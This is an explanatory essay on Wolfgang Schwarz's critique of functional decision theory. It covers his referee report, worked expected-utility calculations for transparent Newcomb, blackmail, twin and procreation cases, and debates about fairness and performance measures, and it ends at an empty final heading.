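# Wolfgang Schwarz's critique of functional decision theory

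## The paper under review and what the referee decided

According to functional decision theory (FDT), a theory of rational choice, you should choose as if you were determining the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to the two theories that dominate the academic debate. Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, and Soares is his colleague there. Yudkowsky is also a celebrity among the "rationalists", a community centred on the web forum LessWrong. They submitted a version of the paper to a philosophy journal, and one referee was Wolfgang Schwarz, an academic philosopher who works on decision theory. Schwarz published parts of his report in the blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*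 (2018), where he also explained why he thinks the theory is wrong.

Schwarz advised the journal to accept a resubmission with major revisions. But the paper had already been revised once and, in his view, still had serious problems, so the editors rejected it, which he calls understandable. He does not normally publish his reports, but he made an exception because the authors are well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their account has had trouble gaining ground among philosophers.

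Schwarz treats whether the paper deserved publication and whether the theory is true as separate questions. He thinks the theory is false and calls some of its recommendations "insane". As a referee he gave that opinion no weight, because the arguments in published papers rarely convince him either. In a 2020 comment he summarized his position, saying that FDT is counter-intuitive, that the arguments for it do not persuade him, and that the paper he read left the theory formally underdeveloped and presented it badly. His objection as a referee was to the development and presentation. The underdevelopment also bears on whether the theory is true, because a theory that isn't completely defined may not give verdicts that could be right or wrong.

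### Three ways of weighing an act

According to all the theories in this dispute, an agent should maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ in which probabilities they use.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had performed. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) considers the procedure that produces her act. In Yudkowsky and Soares's phrasing, she asks which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome, whereas a CDT agent asks which physical act does.

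All three agents make the same choice in most everyday situations. They choose differently when something correlates with the choice without being an effect of it. Suppose a lesion makes people fond of smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the standard analysis, an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes because refraining would not remove the lesion. An FDT agent also smokes, because the cancer does not depend on what her decision procedure outputs.

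In Newcomb's Problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box A containing $1,000 and an opaque box B. The agent can take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted one-boxing, and nothing otherwise. The CDT agent takes both boxes because the choice can't change what is already in box B. The EDT agent takes only box B because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the $1,000,000. The FDT agent also takes only box B, but because the predictor has in effect worked through the agent's decision procedure, so her prediction depends on what that procedure outputs.

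### The same problem with transparent boxes

Schwarz concentrates on a variant in which both boxes are transparent. Yudkowsky and Soares credit it to Gary Drescher. In their version, the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, will leave the $1,000 behind. The question is what an agent who sees two full boxes should do.

The CDT agent reasons that her choice can't remove the million. Both boxes give her $1,001,000 and box B alone gives her $1,000,000, so she takes both. The EDT agent compares the same two amounts and also takes both. When box B was opaque, she took only that box because doing so was evidence that it was full, but now she can see that it is.

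The FDT agent treats the procedure she is running as "the procedure I run on seeing two full boxes" and works out what would follow from each output it could give, rather than starting from the fact that the box is full.

Suppose it outputs one-boxing. With probability 0.99, the predictor foresees this and fills box B, and the agent collects $1,000,000. With probability 0.01, the predictor errs and leaves box B empty. The agent then sees that it is empty, so she would sensibly take both boxes and leave with $1,000.

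Now suppose it outputs two-boxing. With probability 0.01 the predictor errs, fills the box, and the agent takes $1,001,000. With probability 0.99 the predictor gets it right, box B is empty, and the agent leaves with $1,000. The sums are:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares write the calculation with an extra variable, *q*, for the agent's probability of two-boxing in front of an empty box. The figures above set *q* to 1, which they say is the correct value. (In the two-boxing sum, they misprint a term that should be $10,010.) If *q* were 0, the totals would be $990,000 for one-boxing and $10,010 for two-boxing, so one-boxing would still come out ahead. With *q* at 1, it comes out ahead whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 50.03%.

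Oddly, this reasoning gives most of the weight to an empty box when evaluating two-boxing, even though the agent is looking at a full one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this openly. Their agent knows that the million is there, but still counts it against two-boxing that she would probably be looking at an empty box if her procedure had recommended taking both. Schwarz thinks that what she can see is enough to settle what she should do.

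The two sides also describe slightly different problems. Schwarz writes only that the predictor, which he calls a demon, forecasts whether a participant will one-box. He doesn't specify whether she would be looking at a full box or an empty one. This matters for someone who would leave the $1,000 if she saw a full box but take it if she saw an empty one. Under the rule in the paper, she counts as a one-boxer and will very probably find a million. On Schwarz's wording, either forecast about her would come true, because she one-boxes if the demon fills the box and takes both if the demon leaves it empty.

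The FDT agent in the paper makes the same choice as a CDT agent when the box is empty and a different one only when it is full. In one of his complaints, Schwarz illustrates the disagreement with an empty right-hand box and says this involves no loss of generality. That is a mistake for the problem as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, though he could repair the example by filling the box.

### Where the paper fell short

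Schwarz says that a paper published in academic philosophy should make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the existing literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He found that the paper he reviewed met only the first of these standards.

His main complaint about clarity is that the authors switch between two accounts of what an agent should suppose when she weighs an act. Sometimes she supposes that she performs it, and sometimes that FDT outputs it. He recommends that they drop the first account throughout and lists the passages that would have to change. He also objects that their argument treats CDT and EDT as theories with acknowledged failures, when defenders of each deny that these are failures. Repeating familiar cases and asserting that a rival theory gets them wrong will not persuade someone who accepts that theory's answers.

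Schwarz's complaints about the literature are easier to check, and they are partly right. He says that FDT closely resembles two earlier proposals, Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" and the one in David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*, and that Yudkowsky and Soares mention neither. In the version they made public in May 2018, they do list Gauthier among writers who had explored "ideas reminiscent of FDT", along with Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham, Drescher and others, but they cite his 1994 article "Assure and Threaten" rather than the book. They don't mention Fisher. Schwarz had also asked them to explain how FDT relates to its predecessors, and they say little about this beyond claiming that their own contribution is a single simple rule.

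Schwarz may have read a different version of the paper from the one dated May 2018. He quotes a sentence saying that the outcome of a fair problem depends only on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior", but the May 2018 version says only "behavior". The reference to Gauthier could have been added or removed between versions, so it doesn't show that Schwarz overlooked anything.

A related complaint looks overstated when compared with the public version of the paper. Schwarz says that Yudkowsky and Soares ignore almost all the detailed formulations of CDT and mention only the comparatively sketchy one by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal graphs. They do build their formal treatment on Pearl's graphs, but they also say that other formalisations exist and spend some time on a procedure that the philosopher James Joyce devised to help CDT agents through unstable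 decisions.

Schwarz thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revision, and he notes that highly ranked philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions. He denies that the authors' outsider status played any part in the rejection. He says the main reason was that the presentation was "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be".

### Reception since

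Readers have interpreted the rejection differently. In the LessWrong thread *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, one commenter thought it concerned only the writing. The commenter believed Schwarz was confused about the theory but declined to correct him on his blog, because coaching a referee would make him a worse judge of whether the next draft was clear. Other readers found the report encouraging because a specialist thought two people without academic posts had written something a journal might eventually print. Both interpretations fit what Schwarz wrote, but the encouraging one rests on a single referee's opinion, and the editors, who had already given the authors a chance to revise, did not offer them another.

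FDT did reach a leading journal in a separate paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares wrote with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. MIRI announced in its *November 2019 Newsletter* that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted the paper, and it came out in May 2020. *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents FDT as a new theory that solves the counterexamples to both CDT and EDT.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* argues for FDT mainly with different cases, based on a story about a man who tries to flee Death when Death has already predicted where he will go. The manuscript explains that it uses such cases because people's intuitions about them agree more. The paper also concedes that a full statement of FDT needs a theory of what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output, and that nobody yet has one. Its publication counts against the idea that philosophy journals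 were closed to FDT, though it doesn't show that the theory is true.

Acceptance by a journal has not won FDT many converts. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog says that "literally zero" academic decision theorists adopt FDT. He first counted Levinstein as an exception, but now says that Levinstein does not hold the view he helped to present. He says philosophers have long known of similar ideas and have mostly rejected them because the details are very hard to fill in. He grants that one-boxing appeals to many people even when the boxes are transparent, especially to those new to the subject.

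His count is an impression, not a survey, and he is an opponent of the theory who is unsure whether he is senior enough to call himself a philosopher. He also says that academics have responded to FDT more by writing papers that explain their reasoning than by refusing to engage. Yet the two critiques he refers readers to, Schwarz's post and William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), are both informal web pieces. MacAskill, a philosopher who says he is "not much of a decision theorist", introduces his with an apology for being sloppier than a philosophy paper should be. The count of zero also covers only FDT under that name. Spohn, whom Yudkowsky and Soares list as a precursor, argued in *Synthese* in 2012 that causal decision theorists should one-box.

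In 2022 Schwarz replied to a commenter who had told him that his post contained major mistakes and that it was "very concerning" that he had made them. After responding to the technical points, he added, as an anecdotal observation, that the hubris with which people usually defend FDT is another reason it has gained so little ground among academic philosophers.

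## Judging the theory by its verdicts in particular cases

Schwarz's most direct argument against FDT is that it gives bad advice. He uses four cases: Newcomb's Problem with transparent boxes, blackmail, a Prisoner's Dilemma between a woman and her clone, and a choice about whether to have children.

### Blackmail

Stormy has discovered an indiscretion of Donald's and is considering demanding hush money. If Donald refuses and exposes her, his indiscretion also becomes public and both suffer. He would rather pay. Stormy knows this, so she benefits from making the demand. If she expected him to expose her, she would leave him alone. Once she has made the demand, CDT advises Donald to pay and FDT advises him to refuse.

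Schwarz then describes a more extreme case, in which the secret would ruin you and a single payment of $1 would keep it quiet. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people react, though not infallible. Schwarz thinks that you should obviously pay. Under FDT, you should refuse because someone who refuses would probably never have received the demand. "How is that even relevant?" Schwarz asks, since you have already received the demand and can't change that now.

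In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill turns this thought into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what each option would bring you, you should take the one that brings you the most. In his Bomb case, you can pay $100 to take an empty box, or take a free box in which you can see a bomb that will burn you to death. Under FDT, you should take the box with the bomb, because a predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there only after predicting that you would pay.

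Schwarz admits that his verdict on Blackmail is "not much of an objection". He thinks you would be insane to refuse to pay, while Yudkowsky and Soares think you would be irrational to pay. Neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. Soares had made a similar admission a year earlier in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited exchange with an anonymous correspondent. He says that CDT is internally consistent and that no argument would lead a true CDT agent to use another theory for problems that began in its past.

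Soares also appeals to a case, in which a researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI system and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Only a $100 million payment from the system would deactivate the virus. The researcher releases it only if confident that the system will pay. A system that follows CDT pays, even if it had a chance to rewrite itself after the researcher obtained the code, while a system that follows FDT refuses. The case has the same structure as Schwarz's example, but the payment is two thirds of the threatened loss instead of a tiny fraction of it.

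In a later exchange with a defender of FDT, Schwarz said that a counter-intuitive view needs better arguments than an intuitive one, and bet that most people shared his intuitions. His own teaching gives some reason to doubt that they do when both boxes are transparent. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), he reports that many of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported one-boxing in that case.

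### Whether the case can arise

Some defenders reply that Schwarz's example is impossible. A commenter in *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)* wrote that the example rests on a logical inconsistency, and that it doesn't matter if a decision theory fails in situations that could not happen. A reader of Schwarz's blog argued in January 2019 that if the blackmailer never errs and approaches only people who will pay, then nobody ever receives the demand and refuses it.

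Schwarz answered that he had meant the predictors in all his cases to be fallible. A fallible blackmailer will sometimes approach an FDT agent by mistake, so the situation is possible. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread added that a blackmailer might not know that her victim follows FDT, or might be bad at forecasting. The commenter also pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves consider a blackmailer who is very reliable but not perfect, and still advise refusing. The person who had called the case impossible then accepted that other versions were possible, and said that an FDT agent would pay if the demand did not depend on the agent's policy.

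Soares's account in the MIRI dialogue is more careful. He thinks the whole point of deciding is to make bad outcomes inconsistent. A deterministic agent will do only one thing, so she has to reason about options she will not take. In his example, an agent can take $1 or $100 and supposedly knows that she will take the $100 if and only if a cosmic ray has struck her brain, which would mean a $1,000 hospital visit. An EDT agent takes the $1, because taking the $100 would be evidence that the ray had hit her. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100, and the supposed fact about her turns out to be false.

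He treats blackmail similarly. To forecast what an agent will do, a predictor has to imagine her receiving a demand. If the imagined agent refuses, the predictor has no reason to send a real one. As Soares puts it, forcing the contradiction "never works, but it always would've worked".

His worked example is XOR Blackmail. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she won't pay. The correspondent thought that an agent holding the letter should pay, since her house would then have to be free of termites. Soares replies that paying has no effect on termites and only changes the circumstances in which the letter arrives. If the probability of termites is *t*, an agent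 who refuses loses $1,000,000 × *t* on average, and one who pays loses a further $1,000 × (1 − *t*). CDT and FDT refuse, and EDT pays.

Soares says that this case also works with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and probably with one who is right 51% of the time if the termites cost enough compared with the payment. But if the predictor is fallible, a policy of refusing to pay makes a bad situation unlikely but still possible, and Schwarz asks what you should do if you are in it anyway.

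### How reliable the blackmailer has to be

In October 2022 a commenter whom Schwarz addresses as James objected that FDT doesn't always refuse to pay. If the blackmailer is fallible, FDT pays when the demand is small enough, and how small depends on her error rate. James thought this matched the intuition that you should probably refuse to pay $99,000 to avoid a loss of $100,000 but should probably pay $1.

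The calculation is short. Suppose the blackmailer forecasts correctly with probability *p* and makes her demand only if she expects payment. She asks for *c*, and exposure would cost the victim *L*. If the victim's procedure outputs "pay", the demand arrives with probability *p*, for an average loss of *pc*. If it outputs "refuse", the demand arrives only when the blackmailer errs, for an average loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. Refusing is the better policy when (1 − *p*)*L* is less than *pc*, which means when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *c*). Some thresholds are:

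- A demand of 1 against a loss of 9: 0.9
- A demand of $100 million against a loss of $150 million: 0.6
- A demand of $99,000 against a loss of $100,000: about 0.503
- A demand of $1 against a loss of $100,000: about 0.99999

The first pair of numbers comes from an exchange between Schwarz and Heighn, a LessWrong contributor who defends FDT.

If ruin means losing $100,000, FDT recommends paying the $1 unless the blackmailer errs less than about once in 100,000 forecasts. If she is right 99% of the time, refusing costs $1,000 on average and paying costs 99 cents, so FDT would recommend refusing only if she demanded more than about $1,010. James imagined a different kind of error, in which the blackmailer sometimes makes her demand without forecasting anything. If she does this with probability *e* and otherwise forecasts perfectly, refusing costs $100,000 × *e* on average and paying always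 costs $1. FDT then recommends refusing only if *e* is below 1 in 100,000, which is almost the same threshold as before.

Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is. He replied that she could still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing to pay even $1. He is right, because the required reliability, *L*/(*L* + *c*), is below 1 for any finite loss. But she would have to be far better at forecasting than any human blackmailer, so his example is much further from ordinary blackmail than it looks. When the demand is large, CDT gives advice that many people will dislike. If you are certain that the situation will never recur, it recommends paying $99,000 to avoid losing $100,000.

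### Why the earlier odds should matter

As with the transparent boxes, the calculation counts situations that the agent knows she is not in. Nobody at MIRI seems to have replied to Schwarz about his own cases, but two people there defended this kind of reasoning in comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. One of them, the researcher Abram Demski, argues that a decision problem should come with a description of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a choice by the probabilities in that description. He compares someone who objects that a good policy has turned out badly in one unlikely case to a gambler who complains about a sensible bet after seeing the dice.

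The comparison is imperfect, because a gambler places the bet before the dice fall and the blackmail victim chooses afterwards. The other MIRI employee, who was not writing on MIRI's behalf, gave an example without this difference. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, staking $2 against your $1. You can back out if you lose, but if you win, the predictor pays you only if it predicted that you would have paid after losing. Against a perfect predictor, someone who pays her losses gains 50 cents per bet on average, while someone who backs out gains nothing. But under Guaranteed Payoffs, once you have lost, you should keep your dollar.

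Soares's correspondent in the MIRI dialogue raised much the same objection as Schwarz. The correspondent said that FDT may be the best policy to adopt in advance, but that an agent who cares about her own life from now on should do whatever is best given what she has learned. Soares replied that anyone who can commit to following FDT in future problems should do so now, and that he has. He doesn't think he needs any special mechanism for this and says he can simply act as he committed to.

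Schwarz agrees that it would be good to bind yourself to one-boxing before the prediction, if you could. But he thinks an agent who had done this would be blindly carrying out a plan when she reached the boxes, and would no longer be making a decision. If she still had a decision to make, he thinks one-boxing would be irrational. The same distinction would let him say that it is good to have bound yourself to refuse blackmail, but that you should pay if you haven't.

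In the thread on Schwarz's post, a LessWrong contributor called dxu tried to explain why the earlier odds matter. dxu argued that the person facing the demand could be a hypothetical version of you whose response the blackmailer is working out. On this view, you are almost certainly real if you pay and very likely hypothetical if you refuse, and refusing makes the real you less likely ever to face the demand. To show that real outcomes can depend on events that never happen, dxu imagined a superintelligence that pays you $500 if it predicts that you would beat Kasparov at chess.

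When a reader told him about this in 2020, Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He thought he could see what dxu probably meant but found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice. The chess example doesn't supply one, because Schwarz can accept that your winnings depend on how you would have played without accepting that a real blackmail victim should choose as if she might be imaginary.

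Another commenter in the same thread considered two ways of understanding dxu. In the first, the blackmailer creates a conscious simulation of her victim. A simulated victim who cares about the real one might have a causal reason to refuse, so CDT could also recommend refusing, depending on the probabilities. In the second, the blackmailer only looks at the victim's body language, which creates no second person, so the victim would have to doubt whether she exists at all. The commenter found this hard to make sense of.

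Functional decision theorists still use this idea. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog says that many of them have told him that you might be the simulation. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) discusses the related claim that your choice in a Bomb-style case affects a vast number of other versions of you. It objects that we have no reason to think those versions exist.

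### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a Twin

The police have arrested Twinky and her clone. If both confess, each gets five years in prison. If both stay silent, each gets one year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Neither cares what happens to the other. Under CDT, Twinky should confess, because she can't affect what her clone does and confessing gives her a shorter sentence either way. Under FDT, she should stay silent, because she and her clone run the same decision procedure and so will either both stay silent and get one year each or both confess and get five.

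FDT can recommend silence even if the clone isn't a perfect copy of Twinky. If the clone's choice matches Twinky's with probability *r*, whichever way she chooses, silence gives her an average of 10 − 9*r* years in prison and confessing gives her 5*r*. FDT therefore recommends silence if *r* is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

One reader of Schwarz's post pointed out that the philosopher John Leslie had discussed this kind of connection in *Mind* in 1991. Leslie argued that if you have a perfect clone, killing a bird with a stone ensures that your clone kills one too. He called this "quasi-causation". In the MIRI dialogue, Soares compares keeping a New Year's resolution, such as a diet, to cooperating with your future selves, who will reason about it tomorrow much as you do today.

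Schwarz originally called FDT's advice insane in the Twin case too. He later withdrew the word for this case only, calling it "tricky" because it is a version of Newcomb's Problem. He still thinks Twinky should confess, although he accepts that people who stay silent fare better here. His argument about Blackmail doesn't apply here, because the victim in Blackmail knows she has received a demand, while Twinky doesn't know what her clone will do. EDT also recommends silence in the Twin case, since Twinky's silence would be good evidence of her clone's. In Blackmail, EDT and CDT both recommend paying.

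### Procreation

In the last case, you are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make your life miserable. You also have reason to believe that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. You would much rather exist miserably than not exist at all. Schwarz says that FDT tells you to procreate, because if it recommended against procreating, your father might not have had you. Unlike Blackmail, this example targets the way an FDT agent takes into account other people's past choices as well as her own disposition. She does so because she considers what would follow if FDT in general gave a certain recommendation.

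Suppose non-existence has a value of 0, a miserable life 20 and a good life 100. Let *q* be the probability that your father's choice followed FDT's output for this problem, and assume that he would have had you anyway if it didn't. If FDT outputs "procreate", you exist miserably and get 20. If it outputs "don't", you get an average of 100 × (1 − *q*). FDT therefore recommends procreating if *q* is above 0.8. CDT takes your existence as given, compares 100 with 20, and recommends against it. Schwarz says only that there is a "significant probability" that you wouldn't exist, which may not be high enough for FDT to recommend procreating. With these values and a probability of one half, FDT would recommend against it, as CDT does.

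James objected that your father must have had different reasons, because his existence did not depend on his choice the way your existence depends on yours. He would therefore have decided against children, and you would not be here. Schwarz replied that he had claimed only that you had reason to believe your father faced the same choice. This answers the charge of impossibility, but James's point still matters for *q*. If your father had no reason to think that his own father followed FDT, he faced a different problem, and you can't infer what he did from FDT's output for yours. You therefore have to be fairly confident that he was in your position.

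The 2019 commenter on Schwarz's blog raised a further difficulty. If your father was in your position, then so was his father, and so on back. There must have been a first ancestor whose father was not in this position, and that ancestor would have chosen not to procreate, so none of the later generations could exist. This is a problem if everyone's beliefs are true. But suppose your grandfather had a child by accident, and your father had good but misleading evidence that your grandfather had followed FDT in the same situation. Your father could then have had the same probabilities as you and reached the same decision, so one reasonable mistake is enough to start the chain.

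Heighn objects that the comparison is unfair. In *Defending Functional Decision Theory* (2022), he accepts that FDT agents have worse lives than CDT agents in Procreation, but says this is because they face a different problem. Only the FDT agent has a father who shares her theory. (Heighn puts the difference at $990,000, but his own figures, $1,000,000 for the CDT agent and an average of $99,000 for the FDT agent, differ by $901,000.) If the father followed CDT instead, he says, FDT agents would have happy lives and CDT agents would almost certainly not exist.

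*Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* argues that in a world rigged against rational people, being rational sometimes won't make them better off. This argument would also defend FDT, because the misery of its followers in Procreation would not show that they had chosen irrationally.

Heighn proposes a revised case, Procreation*, in which your father followed the same decision procedure as you, whatever it is. In this case, FDT agents procreate and live miserably, while CDT agents don't procreate and almost certainly never exist, so Heighn concludes that FDT wins. A commenter objects that "you already exist" and that FDT wins only if you care about how many branches of reality you exist in. Heighn replies that the same procedure runs first in your father and then, if he procreates, in you, so its output determines whether you exist to make the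 choice.

Procreation* is a fairer way to compare how followers of the two theories do, but it doesn't answer Schwarz's question about what someone who already exists should choose. With the illustrative values and *q* at 0.9, FDT followers get 20 each. Nine in ten CDT followers are never born and the rest get 100, so CDT followers average 10.

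## Judging the theory by how well its followers do

Heighn compares FDT and CDT by asking whose followers end up better off, as do Yudkowsky and Soares in their paper. Yudkowsky and Soares give two other arguments for leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent: a rational agent would have committed to it beforehand, and she should never expect to lose by learning something new. But they think these arguments are persuasive because of a third, that FDT agents get more utility. They ask us to imagine hiding decision theory textbooks from people we love, in case those people adopt the "correct" theory and do worse.

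Their example of FDT beating both rivals is Parfit's Hitchhiker, a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a ride to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. Nothing will force her to pay, but the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents see nothing to gain by paying. They know this in advance, so they can't promise honestly, and the driver usually leaves them behind. An FDT agent would pay, so she can promise honestly and usually gets the ride. If the driver is also 99% accurate about honest promises, FDT agents lose the equivalent of $10,990 on average, and the others lose $990,000.

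### Fair problems

A problem can be designed to reward a bad theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards only people who follow the rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. They therefore limit their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". A predictor who scanned people's brains and punished them for following CDT would be unfair. They consider Newcomb's Problem fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why anyone one-boxes. They say they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

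Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness formally. In a footnote, they imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of an FDT agent. An FDT agent always loses this game, while followers of other theories might win. To be fair, we should compare the FDT agent's score with a CDT agent's score in a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a CDT agent. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether there always is one.

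### One problem or a whole lifetime

Schwarz replies that whether FDT agents do better depends partly on how you measure success. If you compare people in the same situation, CDT agents often win. Someone who has received a blackmail demand loses less by paying, and someone who sees two full boxes gains more by taking both. If you also count which situations people get into, FDT agents can win, because blackmailers tend to avoid them and predictors tend to fill their boxes. Splitting the earlier figures for the transparent boxes by what the agent sees shows both results:

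| | Full box | Empty box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | $1,001,000 (1% of the time) | $1,000 (99%) | $11,000 |
| FDT agent | $1,000,000 (99%) | $1,000 (1%) | $990,010 |

The CDT agent does at least as well whichever box she faces, and far worse on average.

Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count these effects, at least when they come from the agent's own dispositions. The question is then which decision rule an engineer should give an agent so that it gets the most utility over its lifetime. But the answer depends on the environment. If somebody gives FDT agents bad options and CDT agents great ones, the engineer shouldn't build an FDT agent. Heighn calls this point moot, since somebody might equally punish CDT agents.

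In a 2019 comment, Schwarz suggested comparing theories by their results across a wide range of problems, regardless of how those problems came about. He considers this test somewhat better and thinks selfish CDT agents generally win by it, but he added that he couldn't prove it was the better test. Defenders of FDT object to ignoring how a problem came about, so they have no reason to accept this test.

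### Choosing a measure

Schwarz has a similar complaint about the definition of fairness, because "depends on" can mean several things. If an outcome counts as depending on an act whenever the act is evidence for it, EDT will often do best. A defender of CDT can say that Newcomb's Problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can "vaguely see" a reading on which FDT agents do better in the long run in many but not all fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

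Caspar Oesterheld argues more generally, in *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, that there is no agreed way to measure which theory does better, even in a single problem. He suspects that choosing a measure is about as hard as choosing a theory, because each plausible measure goes with a plausible theory. Heighn disagrees, saying that the utilities in a problem are the measure, and suggests an experiment in which 1,000 people play XOR Blackmail, the case with the termites and the honest predictor, with termites in 500 of their houses. He expects it to show that EDT gives the wrong answer.

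The arithmetic supports Oesterheld. Refusers would lose $500 less than payers on average, by the formula given earlier. But the letter goes only to payers without termites and refusers with them, so among recipients, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000. A defender of EDT can say that the comparison among recipients is the right one for somebody holding the letter, and running the experiment wouldn't prove her wrong.

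### Newcomb's Revenge

In 2022 Schwarz described a case, Newcomb's Revenge, in which one-boxers do worse. You can again take an opaque box or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. The demon has tried to work out what you would do in the original Newcomb's Problem. She left the opaque box empty if she concluded that you would one-box there, and put in $1 million if she concluded that you would two-box.

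Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge, as Schwarz confirmed when a reader asked. If the demon is right, people disposed to one-box in the original problem get $1,000 and people disposed to two-box in it get $1,001,000. Schwarz thinks this case is no more far-fetched or unfair than the original. Each demon favours people she believes have a certain disposition, and he asks how anyone could know which demon they are more likely to meet. If both demons are right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $979,000 more than two-boxers in the original and $980,000 less in the Revenge.

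Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered a very similar problem, in which a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to agents if she predicts that they would two-box in Newcomb's Problem. They set aside problems that punish people for rational behaviour in a different problem. Their definition therefore excludes the Revenge without referring to any particular theory, because the million depends on what you would do with another pair of boxes. Schwarz calls the two cases "completely analogous" and doesn't discuss this difference.

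It is less clear whether the difference matters. A defender of CDT thinks that nothing you do now affects the million in either case. Both demons responded earlier to a disposition of yours, and she may see no reason why that disposition should have to concern the boxes in front of you. The reason is clear only if you already think, as FDT implies, that your present choice bears on past predictions of it. So although the exclusion is worded neutrally, its appeal comes largely from FDT.

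Combining the two problems avoids the issue of fairness. Suppose a coin toss decides which demon prepares the boxes, and the agent learns the result before choosing. The outcome now depends only on what she does in the combined problem, so it should count as fair. An FDT agent facing the original boxes would also consider what her choice implied for the Revenge boxes, just as she considers an empty box while looking at a full one. One-boxing in the original would be worth $500,500 on average and two-boxing $501,000, so she would two-box and do as well as a CDT agent. FDT agents are disposed to one-box, and so can be punished by the Revenge demon, only if they expect to meet the original demon more often. It therefore matters which kind of problem is more common.

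### How often such problems arise

In 2023 a reader of Schwarz's post argued that life is full of problems like Newcomb's, citing a 2014 essay by Soares. People constantly judge your character to decide how far to trust you, and they trust you more if you are the sort of person who would honour that trust. Demons who reward untrustworthy people are rare. This is a good answer to Schwarz's question about which demon you are more likely to meet.

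Schwarz agreed that such problems might be common if people cared only about money, pleasure or years in prison. But real people also care about the other prisoner, about integrity and reputation, and about punishing unfair offers. A hitchhiker who would pay more than $1,000 to avoid breaking her word will pay the driver even if she follows CDT. So when people like her trust each other successfully, it doesn't show that anybody needs FDT.

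In his 2018 post, Schwarz said that situations like Newcomb's Problem practically never arise in worlds like ours. In November 2022, a reader signing as D challenged this with a case about autopilots. An aircraft has three identical autopilots and a circuit that obeys the majority, so a cosmic ray that disrupts one of them can't send the plane off course. While the other two are working, the plane turns whichever way they choose, so an autopilot that follows CDT rates turning left and turning right as equally good. Its command matters only if the others have failed, and in that case it should land at the nearest airport. D thought CDT arguably couldn't get the plane to its destination.

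Schwarz replied that the verdict depended on details D hadn't given, and that the system seemed badly designed. It would be better for each autopilot to decide as if the others weren't there. He then offered his own version, in which three human pilots, who all know they are working from the same data, vote on whether to continue or divert. Intuitively they should vote to continue, at least if the risk from cosmic rays is small, and EDT also recommends this. CDT seems to recommend voting to divert, presumably because one pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which would suggest that something had gone wrong. Schwarz called this "at first glance, perplexing" and said it looked like a Newcomb-type problem that was relatively easy to set up. That weakens his earlier claim, although pilots rarely decide by majority vote.

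It isn't clear that FDT would do better. D suspected that FDT autopilots would crash the plane, because they would evaluate each command by imagining that they had also given it in the past, which would conflict with the current instrument readings. Schwarz disagreed at first. He later said he could see the worry, but wanted a simple example to confirm it. He also said he wasn't sure that every AI system should follow CDT. If a system works with others in a known way, it may make more sense to treat them all as one larger agent and optimise that.

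### Changing what the agent wants

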